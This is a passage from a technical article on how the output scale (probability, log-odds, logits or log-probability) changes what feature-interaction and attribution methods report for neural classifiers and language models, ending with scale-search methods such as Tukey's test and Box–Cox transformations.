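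For on/off features, we add up the curvature over the whole jump from off to on. If the log-odds start at b and each feature adds 2, the second difference in probability is the integral of g″(b + s + t) over s and t from 0 to 2, where g converts log-odds to probability. This integral is a weighted total of the curvature between b and b + 4, with the most weight at b + 2.

This explains the three second differences in the opening example. At a baseline of −4, the curvature is positive over the whole range, so the second difference is +0.28. At −2, the positive and negative halves cancel. At 0, the curvature is negative over the whole range, so the second difference is −0.28. The sign depends on the baseline rather than the features. In a film review, the baseline includes all the other words, so the same two compliments can look synergistic in a harsh review and redundant in a warm one.

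The sigmoid can also hide interactions. At p = 0.99, the sigmoid's slope g′ is about 0.01, so a log-odds interaction of 1 adds about 0.01 to the probability, compared with about 0.25 at p = 0.5.

For log-probability, g′ = 1−p and g″ = −p(1−p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 1. When two features push the output in the same direction, their curvature term is therefore negative at any baseline.

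### Archipelago and Shapley interactions

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, describe a method called Archipelago, whose detector squares a second difference:

ω = [f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)]².

Here "first only" means that the first feature keeps its actual value while the second takes a neutral baseline value. The general formula also divides by the distance between actual and baseline values, which the paper sets to 1 for text and images. The detector computes ω once with all the other features at their actual values and once with all of them at baseline, then averages the two results. For classifiers with several classes, the paper assumes f is a class logit.

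If four features each add 2 to a baseline log-odds of −4, every pair scores zero on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, a pair has a second difference of +0.28 when the other two features are off and −0.28 when they are on, because those two features raise the baseline log-odds from −4 to 0. Squaring keeps these differences from cancelling, so every pair scores 0.078. Archipelago then merges interacting pairs that share a feature, so it would put all four features in one group if it ran on probabilities, unless a threshold prevented it, but would leave them separate if it ran on log-odds.

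Archipelago also gives each group of features an attribution, which is the output with only that group at its actual values minus the output with everything at baseline. Because this is a difference between two outputs, its sign, which gives the direction of the group's total effect, is the same on every monotone scale. The choice of scale can still change which features Archipelago puts in the group.

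The Shapley Interaction Index, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages the second difference over every possible setting of the other features. For n features it is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(S),

where S runs over all sets of the other features and Δ(S) is the pair's second difference with S on and the rest off. The weights give each size of S the same total share. In the four-feature example, the sizes 0, 1 and 2 have second differences of +0.28, 0 and −0.28, so the index is exactly zero for every pair. Two detectors that use the same second differences on the same probability scale thus give opposite verdicts. The zero is also an accident of the baseline. If the log-odds start at −6 instead of −4, the index rises to 0.12 for every pair.

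The index does not specify which model output to use. In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) object to applying Shapley methods to a classifier's raw probabilities and propose log-probabilities instead. They consider a classifier whose features a and b are independent within each class. By Bayes' rule, the second difference in log-probability is then log[p(a)p(b) / p(a,b)], which does not depend on the class and is zero if the features are also independent overall. They also reject log-odds. But with two classes and exact conditional probabilities, this term cancels when we subtract one class's log-probability from the other's, so log-odds are additive even if the features are dependent overall.

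### One logistic model, two sets of Shapley values

The ordinary Shapley value, which scores single features, has the same weakness because it divides any interaction among the features involved. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured the effect in a logistic model, whose log-odds are additive. They simulated a million inputs with two independent, normally distributed features, scaled so that the log-odds are a constant plus x₁ + x₂.

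A feature's Shapley value in log-odds is the feature's value minus its mean, regardless of the other feature, but in probability it also depends on the other feature's value and on how much both features vary. When the features had standard deviations of 2 and 1 and the average log-odds were 0, switching scales changed the sign of a feature's contribution in 6.45% of inputs and changed which feature mattered more in 3.53%. With average log-odds of 1, these figures rose to 10.71% and 5.53%.

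A feature's Shapley value can have different signs in log-odds and in probability, even though the sigmoid preserves the order of outputs, because Shapley values compare averages. Suppose the average log-odds are 1 and a feature is at its mean, so its Shapley value in log-odds is zero. When the feature is unknown, the method averages the probability over the feature's possible values, and the flattening of the sigmoid pulls that average towards 0.5. Fixing the feature removes some of the spread and raises the average, so its Shapley value in probability is positive. A feature slightly below its mean can therefore have a negative Shapley value in log-odds and a positive one in probability.

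How often the signs disagree depends on how much of the sigmoid curve the data covers. When the features had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the sigmoid was nearly straight over that range, and the signs disagreed for at most 0.23% of inputs. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, almost every probability was close to 0 or 1, and the signs disagreed for 21%. The output scale also changes feature importance over the whole dataset. When the standard deviations were 5 and 1, the more variable feature was 5 times as important as the other in log-odds and 6.4 times as important in probability.

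### Detectors that measure variance

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measure interactions as a share of variance. Let Fⱼ be the average output when feature j has a given value and the other features vary as they do in the data, and let Fⱼₖ be the same average with features j and k both fixed. After centring these functions at zero, the H-statistic is

H² = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²,

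with both sums running over the data. It is the share of the pair's joint variation that the two separate curves cannot reproduce.

The method works with any output, but its significance test for two-class problems uses the probability scale. The test creates artificial data from an additive model F by setting the probability p of the positive class to (1 + F)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Between those limits, F equals 2p − 1, so the test checks whether probabilities are additive. With enough data, it would detect "interactions" in a population whose log-odds are perfectly additive.

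Because H² is a ratio, it can grow while the interaction shrinks. Take two features that each add 2 to the log-odds, with all four combinations equally common. At a baseline of −4, the second difference in probability is 0.28 and H² is 0.14. At a baseline of −8, the second difference falls to 0.013, but H² rises to 0.22 because the main effects shrink proportionally more. A model of a rare disease can therefore have a large H-statistic for every pair of strong risk factors. Comparing partial dependence on another scale requires transforming the model's outputs before averaging them, as the two-sentence example showed earlier.

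Functional ANOVA, which Lengerich and colleagues use to separate main effects from interactions, splits a model's output into a constant, main effects, pairwise terms and so on. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks that predict quantities. The interaction map for features j and k is the average output given both features, minus their two main effects and the overall mean, and the strength of the interaction is the map's root mean square. *ORACLE* estimates the map by dividing each feature's range into bins and fitting a table of effects to the network's raw predictions, which are on the same scale as the training target. A network trained on prices and one trained on log prices can therefore give different maps even if both predict perfectly.

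Lengerich and colleagues show how an interaction fades as the scale changes. They drew X₁ and X₂ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

Y = (1 − λ) log(X₁X₂) + λX₁X₂.

The output is the product itself at λ = 1 and the product's logarithm at λ = 0, where the interaction disappeared. At every other value of λ, the interaction had the same shape, a continuous version of XOR, and it grew stronger as λ approached 1.

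The chain rule explains why the interaction has the same shape at every λ. If u = X₁X₂, the mixed derivative of u is 1, so the converted interaction is (1 − λ)/u + λ. The curvature term is −(1 − λ)/u, and the two sum to λ everywhere. The strength of the interaction therefore falls linearly as λ decreases, but its share of the variance falls much faster because the logarithm makes the main effects larger. The functional ANOVA formula gives a share of 14% at λ = 1, about 5% at λ = 0.9 and 0.3% at λ = 0.5. A researcher who relies on a detector that reports shares, or who ignores small shares, could therefore conclude that the interaction is gone at λ = 0.5, although it still has half the strength it had at λ = 1.

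### Derivatives and ReLU networks

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, use mixed derivatives directly. Their method, Integrated Hessians, follows the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the mixed derivative along the way:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · fᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

with α and β running from 0 to 1. For networks with several outputs, they take f to be the output "indexed into the correct output class", a description that fits a logit and a probability equally well.

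In one of Janizek and colleagues' examples, the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interact positively with one another. They attribute this to saturation, since each further negative adjective adds less to an already negative review. But if the output is the probability of a positive review, the sigmoid alone produces the same pattern. Each adjective has a negative slope, so the product of two slopes is positive, and the sigmoid's curvature is also positive below p = 0.5, which makes the interaction positive. We would have to run the method on the log-odds to tell whether they saturate too.

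The table shows the detectors' results when they run on the predicted probability of a model whose log-odds are b + 2x₁ + 2x₂. The features go from 0 to 1, and where a detector's result depends on how common each of the four combinations is, all four are equally common. Every entry would be zero if the detectors ran on the log-odds instead.

| Detector | b = −4 | b = −2 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
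| Shapley Interaction Index | +0.280 | 0 | −0.280 |
| Archipelago | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |
| H² | 0.144 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Functional ANOVA strength | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Hessians | +0.063 | +0.016 | −0.069 |

Integrated Hessians gives a nonzero interaction even at b = −2, where the second difference is zero. Its formula gives more weight to the part of the path near the baseline input, where the sigmoid's curvature is positive, so the positive and negative contributions do not quite cancel.

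ReLU networks need separate treatment. Their logits are piecewise linear, so f₁₂ is zero inside every linear piece, and only the curvature term survives in the chain rule. With two classes, the local interaction in probability is

p(1−p)(1−2p) · s₁ · s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the logit difference on that piece. Almost everywhere, then, the second derivatives of the probability come from the softmax alone. Janizek and colleagues point out that earlier methods based on second derivatives find no interactions in ReLU networks. That is what happens on the logits. On probabilities the same methods return plenty of nonzero scores, which is arguably worse, because those scores contain only slopes and the softmax's own bend.

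Local second derivatives can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the log-odds are ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and then rises. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is AND in log-odds, and the second difference is +1 in log-odds and +0.231 in probability. But the local second derivative of the probability is zero below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and negative above it. Over the unit square, the negative region contributes −0.019 to the second difference in probability, and the crease along the line contributes +0.250. A detector that samples single points will almost surely miss the crease, which is the only source of positive interaction.

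After training, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the smooth function SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)). This spreads each crease over a narrow band where the second derivative is no longer zero, which brings back the interactions that the creases create. A larger β approximates the ReLU more closely but narrows the band, and their bound on the number of points needed to approximate the integral grows with β² for a one-layer network. The replacement doesn't remove the curvature term, so users still have to choose between logits and probabilities.

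### A detector that reads the weights

Neural Interaction Detection ranks interactions without differentiating the output or comparing its values. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the score of a pair is

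z · min(|w₁|, |w₂|),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights from the two features into the unit, and z measures the unit's influence on the output. To get z, they multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add up the paths. The pair's total score is the sum over all units. They chose the minimum after comparing six kinds of average on ten synthetic functions.

The sigmoid has no weights, so applying it to the output leaves every interaction score unchanged. The method still measures interactions on a particular scale, which is fixed at the point where the weights end. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that is the logit, the value before the sigmoid or softmax. The premise that features interact only through common hidden units relies on this choice, because it assumes that the last step is a weighted sum, which creates no interactions. If the final sigmoid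 counted as a hidden unit, all features would share it.

The output scale affects Neural Interaction Detection through training. If the features have additive effects on the logarithm of a price, a network trained on log prices can process each feature separately, while a network trained on prices has to combine the features in its hidden units. Neural Interaction Detection would then find interactions in the network trained on prices, but not necessarily in the one trained on log prices.

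The weight-based scores also don't measure additivity at the output of the last weighted layer. For inputs of 0 or more, a network with one hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and a network with two, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), both compute the additive function x₁ + x₂. With all weights set to 1, the pair scores 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Janizek and colleagues criticise the method because networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in their first layers.

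Interaction scores can also pick up main effects. To prevent this, Tsang, Cheng and Liu add small networks that each take one feature as input, which should leave the main network to model the interactions. On one synthetic function, this raised the quality of the ranking from 0.85 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On another, it lowered the quality from 0.98 to 0.70, because the small networks fit the part of a three-way interaction that could be approximated by a separate curve for each feature.

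### From a few interactions to many

A curved scale can create interactions among three or more features, as well as between pairs. If f is additive, differentiating g(f) in three features gives g‴(f) · f₁ · f₂ · f₃, and the pattern continues for larger sets. A few additive effects can therefore produce a very long list of interactions.

To count the terms, code each of L on/off features as −1 or +1. Any function of them is then a sum

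f(x) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …,

with 2ᴸ coefficients, one for each set of features. This is a Fourier expansion, and for two features β₁₂ is a quarter of the second difference. Now apply the exponential to an additive function in which every feature has the coefficient a. Since exp(ax) = cosh a + x · sinh a when x is −1 or +1, the coefficient for any set of k features is (tanh a)ᵏ times the constant term. With a = 1, switching on a feature multiplies the output by about 7.4, which is also roughly what adding 2 to the log-odds does to a very small probability. The coefficients are then 0.76 of the constant for single features, 0.58 for pairs and 0.44 for triples. With eight features, the additive function had no interaction terms, and its exponential has 247.

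Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, give a general reason to expect this. They study proteins, where a global nonlinearity g often seems to act on a simpler hidden score f, and where "epistasis" is the biologists' word for interaction. Their argument uses an uncertainty principle, a theorem that a function cannot be concentrated in two different representations at once. Let **f** be the list of the function's outputs for all 2ᴸ inputs and **β** the list of its 2ᴸ coefficients. For on/off features,

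H(**f**) + H(**β**) ≥ L log 2.

Here H is the entropy of a list after each entry is squared and divided by the sum of the squares. It is zero when only one entry is nonzero, and it reaches its maximum, L log 2, when all entries have the same absolute value. AND is the extreme case because it is nonzero for only one input, so H(**f**) is zero and H(**β**) must be at its maximum. For eight features, all 256 coefficients of AND do have the same absolute value.

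A steep curve such as the exponential makes the largest outputs dominate, which lowers H(**f**). If H(**f**) falls far enough, the bound requires the coefficients to spread out. Other curves can remove interactions, as the logarithm does for a product. This is consistent with the bound, which a function with few interactions and evenly spread outputs easily satisfies. Entropy is only a rough count of interactions, since adding a constant to every output changes both entropies but no interactions.

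In their main simulation, Brookes and colleagues generated a random hidden score for eight on/off features, with only pairwise interactions, and then applied g(f) = exp(10f). The transformed function had many more interactions, including three-way interactions that the hidden score lacked. With this function, one extra unit of the hidden score multiplies the output by about 22,000. Brookes and colleagues say they chose such a severe curve to exaggerate the effect, and that curves in real data tend to look more like a sigmoid. In further simulations they tried a sigmoid, a cubic and a cut-off that sets all low values to zero, with 200 random functions for each setting. More strongly curved transformations again concentrated the outputs and spread out the coefficients.

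This makes interactions harder to find as well as more numerous. Methods that recover a function from a small sample usually assume that few coefficients matter, and the number of noiseless measurements they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients that matter. Brookes and colleagues saw a similar effect in neural networks. They trained networks on 256 of the 1,024 possible inputs to functions of ten features, using squared error on the transformed outputs. The more the transformation had spread out the coefficients, the worse the networks ranked the full set of inputs, even though the transformation had not changed the correct ranking.

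## Why a class's logit is not a well-defined scale when there are many classes

Running every detector on one class's logit, as Archipelago does, avoids the distortion from the sigmoid described in the last section. However, a model's predictions do not determine its logits, so two networks can give the same probabilities for every input even though two features interact in a class's logit in one network and not in the other.

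### Adding the same function to every logit

Let z₁, …, zₙ be a network's logits for an input x, and add the same function t(x) to all of them. The new probability of class c is

exp(z_c + t) / Σ exp(zₖ + t) = eᵗ exp(z_c) / (eᵗ Σ exp(zₖ)) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(zₖ),

which is the old probability. The function t can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every class.

Adding t to every logit z_c adds t's second difference to that of z_c, and we can choose t freely. For two on/off features, t = 5x₁x₂ adds 5 to the second difference of every logit. A network with one hidden layer can do this with one extra unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), connected to every logit with a weight of 5. If the logits were additive before, Archipelago's score for the pair rises from 0 to 25, although every prediction stays the same.

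Setting t = −z_c instead makes the logit of class c zero for every input, which removes all of its interactions, even one with the pattern of XOR. The two-by-two rule doesn't apply here because it covers only functions of the measured output, while t also depends on the input. The shift moves the interaction to the other logits. A common shift leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so it can make all the logits additive at once only if every difference is already additive. In that case, subtracting z₁ from every logit is enough.

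Main effects are just as arbitrary. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) plots six models with three classes and one feature. In one model all three logits rise with the feature, in another all three fall, and in another they oscillate. Yet all six make identical predictions: one class steadily becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

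Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call individual logits "meaningless on their own" for this reason. They hypothesize that explanations based on single logits often look sensible anyway because each logit acts as the logarithm of a density, which measures how common such an input is together with that class. The part that all logits share would then describe how typical the input is, whatever its class. An interaction in one logit could therefore partly reflect which features tend to occur together, rather than how the network tells the classes apart.

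### An altered image classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same quantity t to every logit of VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They set t to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. This left all the predictions unchanged.

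They then compared the two networks using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that matter for a class. Grad-CAM weights a layer's activation maps by the gradients of the class's score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The score can be the logit (pre-softmax) or the probability (post-softmax). With logits, the original network's heatmap highlighted a soccer ball in a photograph, but the altered network's heatmap highlighted the top left corner. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze" and in a photograph of a dog. With probabilities, the two networks gave the same heatmaps.

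These heatmaps show the effects of single regions, but adding t to every logit can also change interactions. If t were the product of two activations, it would add the same interaction between them to every logit.

Training does not correct a shift shared by all the logits, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas warn that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. But they built their example by hand, so we can't tell from it how large the shared shift is in ordinary networks.

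The shift shared by all the logits is plausibly small. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so the derivatives sum to zero across classes. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's weights therefore cancel across classes, and the average of the classes' weights keeps its random starting value. With a thousand classes, that average is typically about 1/32 the size of one class's starting weights. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately do not preserve this cancellation, but it may still help explain why single logits "tend to work in practice", as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that replace a language model's internal activations with those from another run.

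### Logit differences and centred logits

The simplest fix is to subtract one class's logit from another's, which cancels t. With two classes there is only one such difference, apart from its sign, but with more we have to choose which class's logit to subtract.

Subtracting the average of all the logits avoids that choice:

z_c − (1/n) Σ zₖ.

This centred logit is the average difference between class c's logit and each class's logit, including its own, so t cancels here too. Centring the logits appeared with DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's output with its output on a reference input and divides the change among the features. DeepLIFT works on logits because probabilities saturate. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a sigmoid receives the sum of two inputs. An input of 100 contributes 0.5 to the probability when the other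 input is 0, but only 0.25 when the other is also 100. Its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases.

An input that raises all logits equally has no effect on the probabilities, so an attribution method should give it no credit. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT ensures this by centring the final layer's weights. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) instead subtracts the mean contribution to all classes from the contribution to each class. TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, also centres logits by default.

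Centring gives every class equal weight, even very unlikely ones. Suppose three logits are 0, 0 and −100 + 3x₁x₂. The first two classes each have a probability of 0.5 to more than 40 decimal places, whatever the features. Yet the first class's centred logit has a second difference of −1, which comes entirely from the third class, which the model almost never predicts.

### Three classes

"The logit scale" can refer to several quantities, and whether two features interact can depend on which quantity is used. Suppose a network has three classes with logits 0, 2x and 2y, where x and y are on/off features. The table gives five quantities for the first class.

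| Quantity for the first class | Neither | x only | y only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference with the second class | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Centred logit | 0 | −0.667 | −0.667 | −1.333 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −1.099 | −2.240 | −2.240 | −2.759 | +0.622 |
| Log-odds against the rest | −0.693 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −2.693 | +0.868 |

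The zero in the first row depends on an arbitrary choice, since a common shift could replace it with any number. The next two zeros don't depend on that choice, and every logit difference and centred logit in this network is additive. But the features interact in the first class's log-probability and in its log-odds against the rest.

The word "log-odds" is a frequent source of confusion here. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 study of activation patching, uses the difference between the logits of two names and correctly describes it as the log-odds between those names. These are the odds of one name against the other when we ignore all other tokens. The log-odds in the table's last row compare a class with all the others combined. For the first class, they are

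log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = 0 − log(e²ˣ + e²ʸ).

The interaction comes from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which behaves like a smooth maximum. Turning on x raises the second class's logit above the third's, and log(e²ˣ + e²ʸ) rises from 0.69 to 2.13. Then turning on y only brings the third class's logit level with the second's, so the logarithm rises by just 0.57. Either feature alone therefore lowers the first class's log-odds by 1.43, but both together lower them by only 2.

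The log-probability has the same source of interaction:

log p₁ = 0 − log(1 + e²ˣ + e²ʸ).

The sum in the log-probability also includes the first class, whose constant term of 1 weakens the interaction. For any class c, log p_c is z_c minus the logarithm of this sum, so log-probabilities are themselves logits after a common shift. All three classes therefore have the same second difference in log-probability, +0.62. The log-odds against the rest use a different sum for each class. For the second class they are 2x − log(1 + e²ʸ), which is additive. The third class's log-odds are also additive, so x and y interact only in the first class's log-odds against the rest.

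### What the softmax adds

For features that vary continuously, we can write down exactly what the sum of exponentials adds. Let aₖ and bₖ be the slopes of class k's logit in two features. If all the logits are additive, then

∂² log p_c / ∂x₁∂x₂ = −[Σ pₖaₖbₖ − (Σ pₖaₖ)(Σ pₖbₖ)].

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of the two features' slopes across the classes, with each class weighted by its probability. For the log-odds of class c against the rest, the same formula applies if we leave out class c and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With two classes, only one other class remains, so the covariance is zero and the log-odds are additive.

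In the three-class example, the covariance is negative because each feature raises the logit of a different rival class, so the interaction is positive. If both features raised the same rival's logit, with logits of 0, 2x + 2y and 0, the second difference of the first class's log-odds would be −0.46 instead of +0.87. The interaction's sign therefore depends on which rival logits the features raise, even though neither feature changes the first class's own logit.

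With three or more classes, additive logits can produce an interaction in a class's probability that no monotone transformation removes. Suppose three classes have logits 2x, 4x and 4y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. When y is 0, turning x on lowers the first class's probability from 0.333 to 0.117, because x raises the second class's logit more than the first's. When y is 1, the third class has most of the probability before x is turned on, and x doesn't change its logit, so turning x on raises the first class's probability from 0.018 to 0.063. Because the effect of x changes sign, no monotone transformation of that probability is additive in x and y, even though every difference between logits is. This reversal can't happen with two classes, because each class's probability is then a monotone transformation of the logit difference. With three or more, the difference between two logits also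 depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

We can avoid choosing a single comparison by keeping all the logit differences together. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, do this for Shapley values. They object that explaining each class against the rest ignores the relative sizes of the other probabilities. With three classes, they represent each prediction as a point in a plane with coordinates

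(1/√2) log(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃).

Each feature's contribution is then an arrow in this plane, and the arrows add up to the step from the average prediction to the actual one. In the same coordinates, a pair's second difference is also an arrow, and its length is zero exactly when every logit difference is additive, as in the example with logits 0, 2x and 2y. With n classes, however, each interaction consists of n − 1 numbers, which is a lot to read if n is the size of a language model's vocabulary.

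### The choice of comparison

Most researchers therefore compare one class with another, and the result depends on which class they choose for the comparison. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model of nearly four million births that predicts whether an infant survives or dies from one of several causes. When they plotted each cause's logit relative to survival, all the curves fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risks did not differ more by cause. The plots were correct as comparisons with survival, but the predicted probability of death from an accident was lower for the smallest babies.

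Zhang and colleagues fix this by adding the same function of each feature to all the classes' curves. They choose the function so that each curve rises or falls with the average log-probability of its class and the curves are otherwise as smooth as possible. To do this, they centre the slopes on their mean unless that would give a curve the wrong direction.

A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token that could come next. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked which words lead GPT-2 to continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a comparison, their methods usually identified the word just before the prediction, which mainly helps determine the predicted word's grammatical form. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the methods identified "dog", but when the alternative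 was "walking", they identified "stop".

Whether two features interact also depends on the alternative class, because the second difference of a logit difference is the target's second difference minus the alternative's. Suppose that "stop" and "dog" have a second difference of 1.5 in the logits of "barking" and "walking", but 0 in the logit of "crying". The two words then interact when we compare "barking" with "crying", but not when we compare it with "walking". Shifting all three logits by the same amount on each input could change their second differences to 0, 0 and −1.5 without changing either comparison.

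A target token may have fewer meaningfully different alternatives than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 alternative tokens by the explanation each one produced and found that related tokens were often in the same group. When the target was "he", for example, one group consisted of female pronouns. A researcher could therefore choose a grammatical or semantic contrast and check whether an interaction is similar across the tokens that express it.

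A comparison between two tokens also leaves out whatever affects both. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a text in which John and Mary visit a store and John then gives some milk to someone. It breaks off before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" ignores any part of the model that merely makes a name more likely. The log-probability of "Mary" includes it, as we can see by splitting it into two terms:

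log p(Mary) = log[p(Mary) + p(John)] + log[p(Mary) / (p(Mary) + p(John))].

The first term measures how likely the model is to choose either of these names, and the second depends only on the logit difference. Two features could interact strongly in the first term even if their effects on the logit difference are additive. We can ignore that interaction when explaining how the model chooses between the names, but not when explaining why it produces "Mary" at all.

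A logit difference can also rise without the target becoming more likely, if the alternative becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda, who generally trust logit differences most, therefore advise also checking each answer's logit or log-probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. The probabilities help separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary.

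### Heatmaps before and after the softmax

For Grad-CAM, there is an exact formula linking explanations of probabilities to explanations of logits. Let E_c be the heatmap for class c's logit and P_c the heatmap for its probability, both before Grad-CAM discards the negative parts. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that

P_c = p_c Σ pₖ (E_c − Eₖ), summed over all classes k other than c.

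The proof applies the chain rule to the softmax. For any activation a, this gives ∂p_c/∂a = p_c Σₖ pₖ (∂z_c/∂a − ∂zₖ/∂a). Before it drops negative values, Grad-CAM is linear in these derivatives, so the heatmap for p_c is the same weighted sum of differences between the heatmaps for z_c and zₖ.

The theorem explains why the probability heatmaps did not change under Lerma and Lucas's alteration. A common shift adds the same map to E_c and every Eₖ, so that map cancels in each difference. The theorem also explains one of Cai's examples, a picture of a cat and a boxer dog. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog, but the probability heatmap does not, because the formula subtracts the heatmap for "boxer".

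For log-probability, the heatmap is P_c divided by p_c. Grad-CAM rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so this one should look like P_c. Lerma and Lucas found the two barely distinguishable in a Grad-CAM example.

The theorem does not make probabilities the best choice for every image. If the model is almost certain of class c, every other pₖ is close to zero and the whole heatmap fades. In one of Cai's examples, a network identifies an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability heatmap fails to highlight the animal, while the logit heatmap succeeds. Cai proposes adding the logit to the log-probability, which gives the heatmap

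E_c + Σ pₖ (E_c − Eₖ).

This prevents the fading, but nothing cancels a shift in the first E_c, so adding the same amount to every class's logit changes the heatmap again. In Lerma and Lucas's altered network, the top left corner would still distort the heatmap.

The theorem also concerns slopes, whereas interactions depend on how slopes change. The interaction in log-probability is a similar weighted average, with the interaction in each logit difference replacing the difference between heatmaps, minus the covariance of the two features' slopes across classes. In the network with logits 0, 2x and 2y, the weighted average is zero everywhere, so the second difference of +0.62 comes entirely from the covariance.

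## How to look for a scale on which effects add

In the examples so far, we chose a scale and then checked whether effects add on it. We can also search for a scale on which they do. Statisticians have done this since the 1940s, and geneticists have more recently built methods that also work on trained networks.

### Tukey's test

John Tukey's test of 1949 applies to a table with one measurement per cell. Without repeated measurements, we can't separate noise from interaction if every cell may have its own interaction, so Tukey looked for a single pattern. Write μ for the table's average, αᵢ for the average of row i minus μ, and βⱼ for the average of column j minus μ. The model is

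yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + λαᵢβⱼ + noise,

and least squares gives λ = Σ yᵢⱼαᵢβⱼ / (Σ αᵢ² · Σ βⱼ²). The test compares the variation that this one extra term explains with the variation that remains. In a two-by-two table nothing remains, so we can calculate λ but not test it.

Tukey chose a product of main effects because a curved scale produces that pattern. If y = g(s) and s is additive, the curvature term from the chain rule gives λ ≈ g″/(g′)² near the middle of the table. Now suppose that raising the outputs to some power q would make them additive, so that g(s) = s^(1/q). The ratio g″/(g′)² is then (1 − q)/y, and setting y to its average μ gives

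q ≈ 1 − λμ.

For the four room areas of 6, 12, 12 and 24 square metres, μ is 13.5 and λ is 1/13.5, so q = 0, which means the logarithm. For the lung cancer risks, the formula gives an approximate power of 0.03, which is close to the 0.074 that removes the interaction exactly, even though the risks differ by a factor of 40.

A network's outputs contain no sampling noise, so the significance test means little for them, but λ still indicates the direction and rough strength of the curvature. It does not measure other kinds of interaction, such as XOR, where the main effects are zero and so λ is undefined.

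### Box–Cox transformations

George Box and David Cox replaced this approximation with a search over powers. For positive outputs, they defined

y⁽q⁾ = (yᵠ − 1)/q, or log y when q = 0.

Subtracting 1 and dividing by q makes the Box-Cox family, (yᵠ − 1)/q, continuous at q = 0. OnlineStatBook's *Box-Cox Transformations* explains that the formula approaches log y as q approaches 0, because yᵠ = exp(q log y) ≈ 1 + q log y for small q. Dividing by q also keeps the outputs in order when q is negative.

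For each q, we transform the outputs, fit an additive model and compute the likelihood of the data, assuming normal noise with the same spread in every cell. We then keep the q with the highest likelihood. The likelihood includes a correction for how much each transformation compresses the outputs, because otherwise a transformation could get the highest likelihood just by shrinking all the residuals.

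Assuming equal spread can determine whether the effects appear additive. Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, made up a table whose raw medians double with each step along a row or column, as a multiplying rule predicts. Rescaling the responses to equalise their spread makes the effects additive. But if we assume that the spread grows with the value, the same data support the multiplying rule. For a network without noise, we can skip the likelihood and compare how much of the variance an additive model explains at each q.

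Powers also cover only a small part of the possible scales. For example, no power of a probability p equals its log-odds, although the Box–Cox formula gives the log-odds at q = 0 when applied to the odds p/(1−p).

### Testing for any monotone scale

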